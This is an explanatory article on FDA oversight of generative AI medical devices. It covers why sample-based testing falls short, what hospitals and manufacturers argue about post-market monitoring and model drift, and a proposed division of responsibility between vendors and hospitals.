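Older testing methods may not work for generative AI devices. A developer can run a risk score on 10,000 past patients and count the mistakes, but a generative system can receive any question, in any wording, and answer it in so many ways that no sample comes close to covering every possibility. RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA thinks such testing may be impractical for these devices. The agency has raised the alternative of assessing them somewhat as hospitals assess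 a new doctor, who passes examinations and then proves competent with real patients.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, submitted its recommendations on the last day (*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Health care providers broadly want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

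In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association had already asked for more monitoring by vendors. It wanted the FDA to set risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and to collect reports of AI-specific harm. It also pointed to the limited resources of rural and safety-net hospitals, 24x7 reported. Device makers were less keen on new monitoring. A manufacturers' trade group argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need any after they go on sale, according to Healthcare Dive.

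The manufacturers' argument leaves out drift. Even a locked model can perform worse when a hospital's patients change. The providers have a stronger case, because a vendor can spot a fault that recurs across its customers and only the vendor can repair the model.

But a vendor can't do all of this work from a distance. It may not know that nurses have been silencing the alert, or that a ward has started recording blood pressure half as often. A sensible division would make the vendor responsible for the model and for warning customers about faults, and the hospital responsible for checking that the tool suits its patients and that staff use it properly. The contract would have to give the vendor the hospital data it needs to do its part.

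On August 13, 2026, the American Hospital Association also urged the FDA to make permanent its lenient treatment of decision support software that gives a single recommendation. This could bring useful tools to hospitals sooner, but it would leave more products outside the device rules under which providers want developers to be responsible for safety. For those products, the main protection for patients would be the hospital's own testing and its contract with the vendor, unless Congress or the courts intervene.
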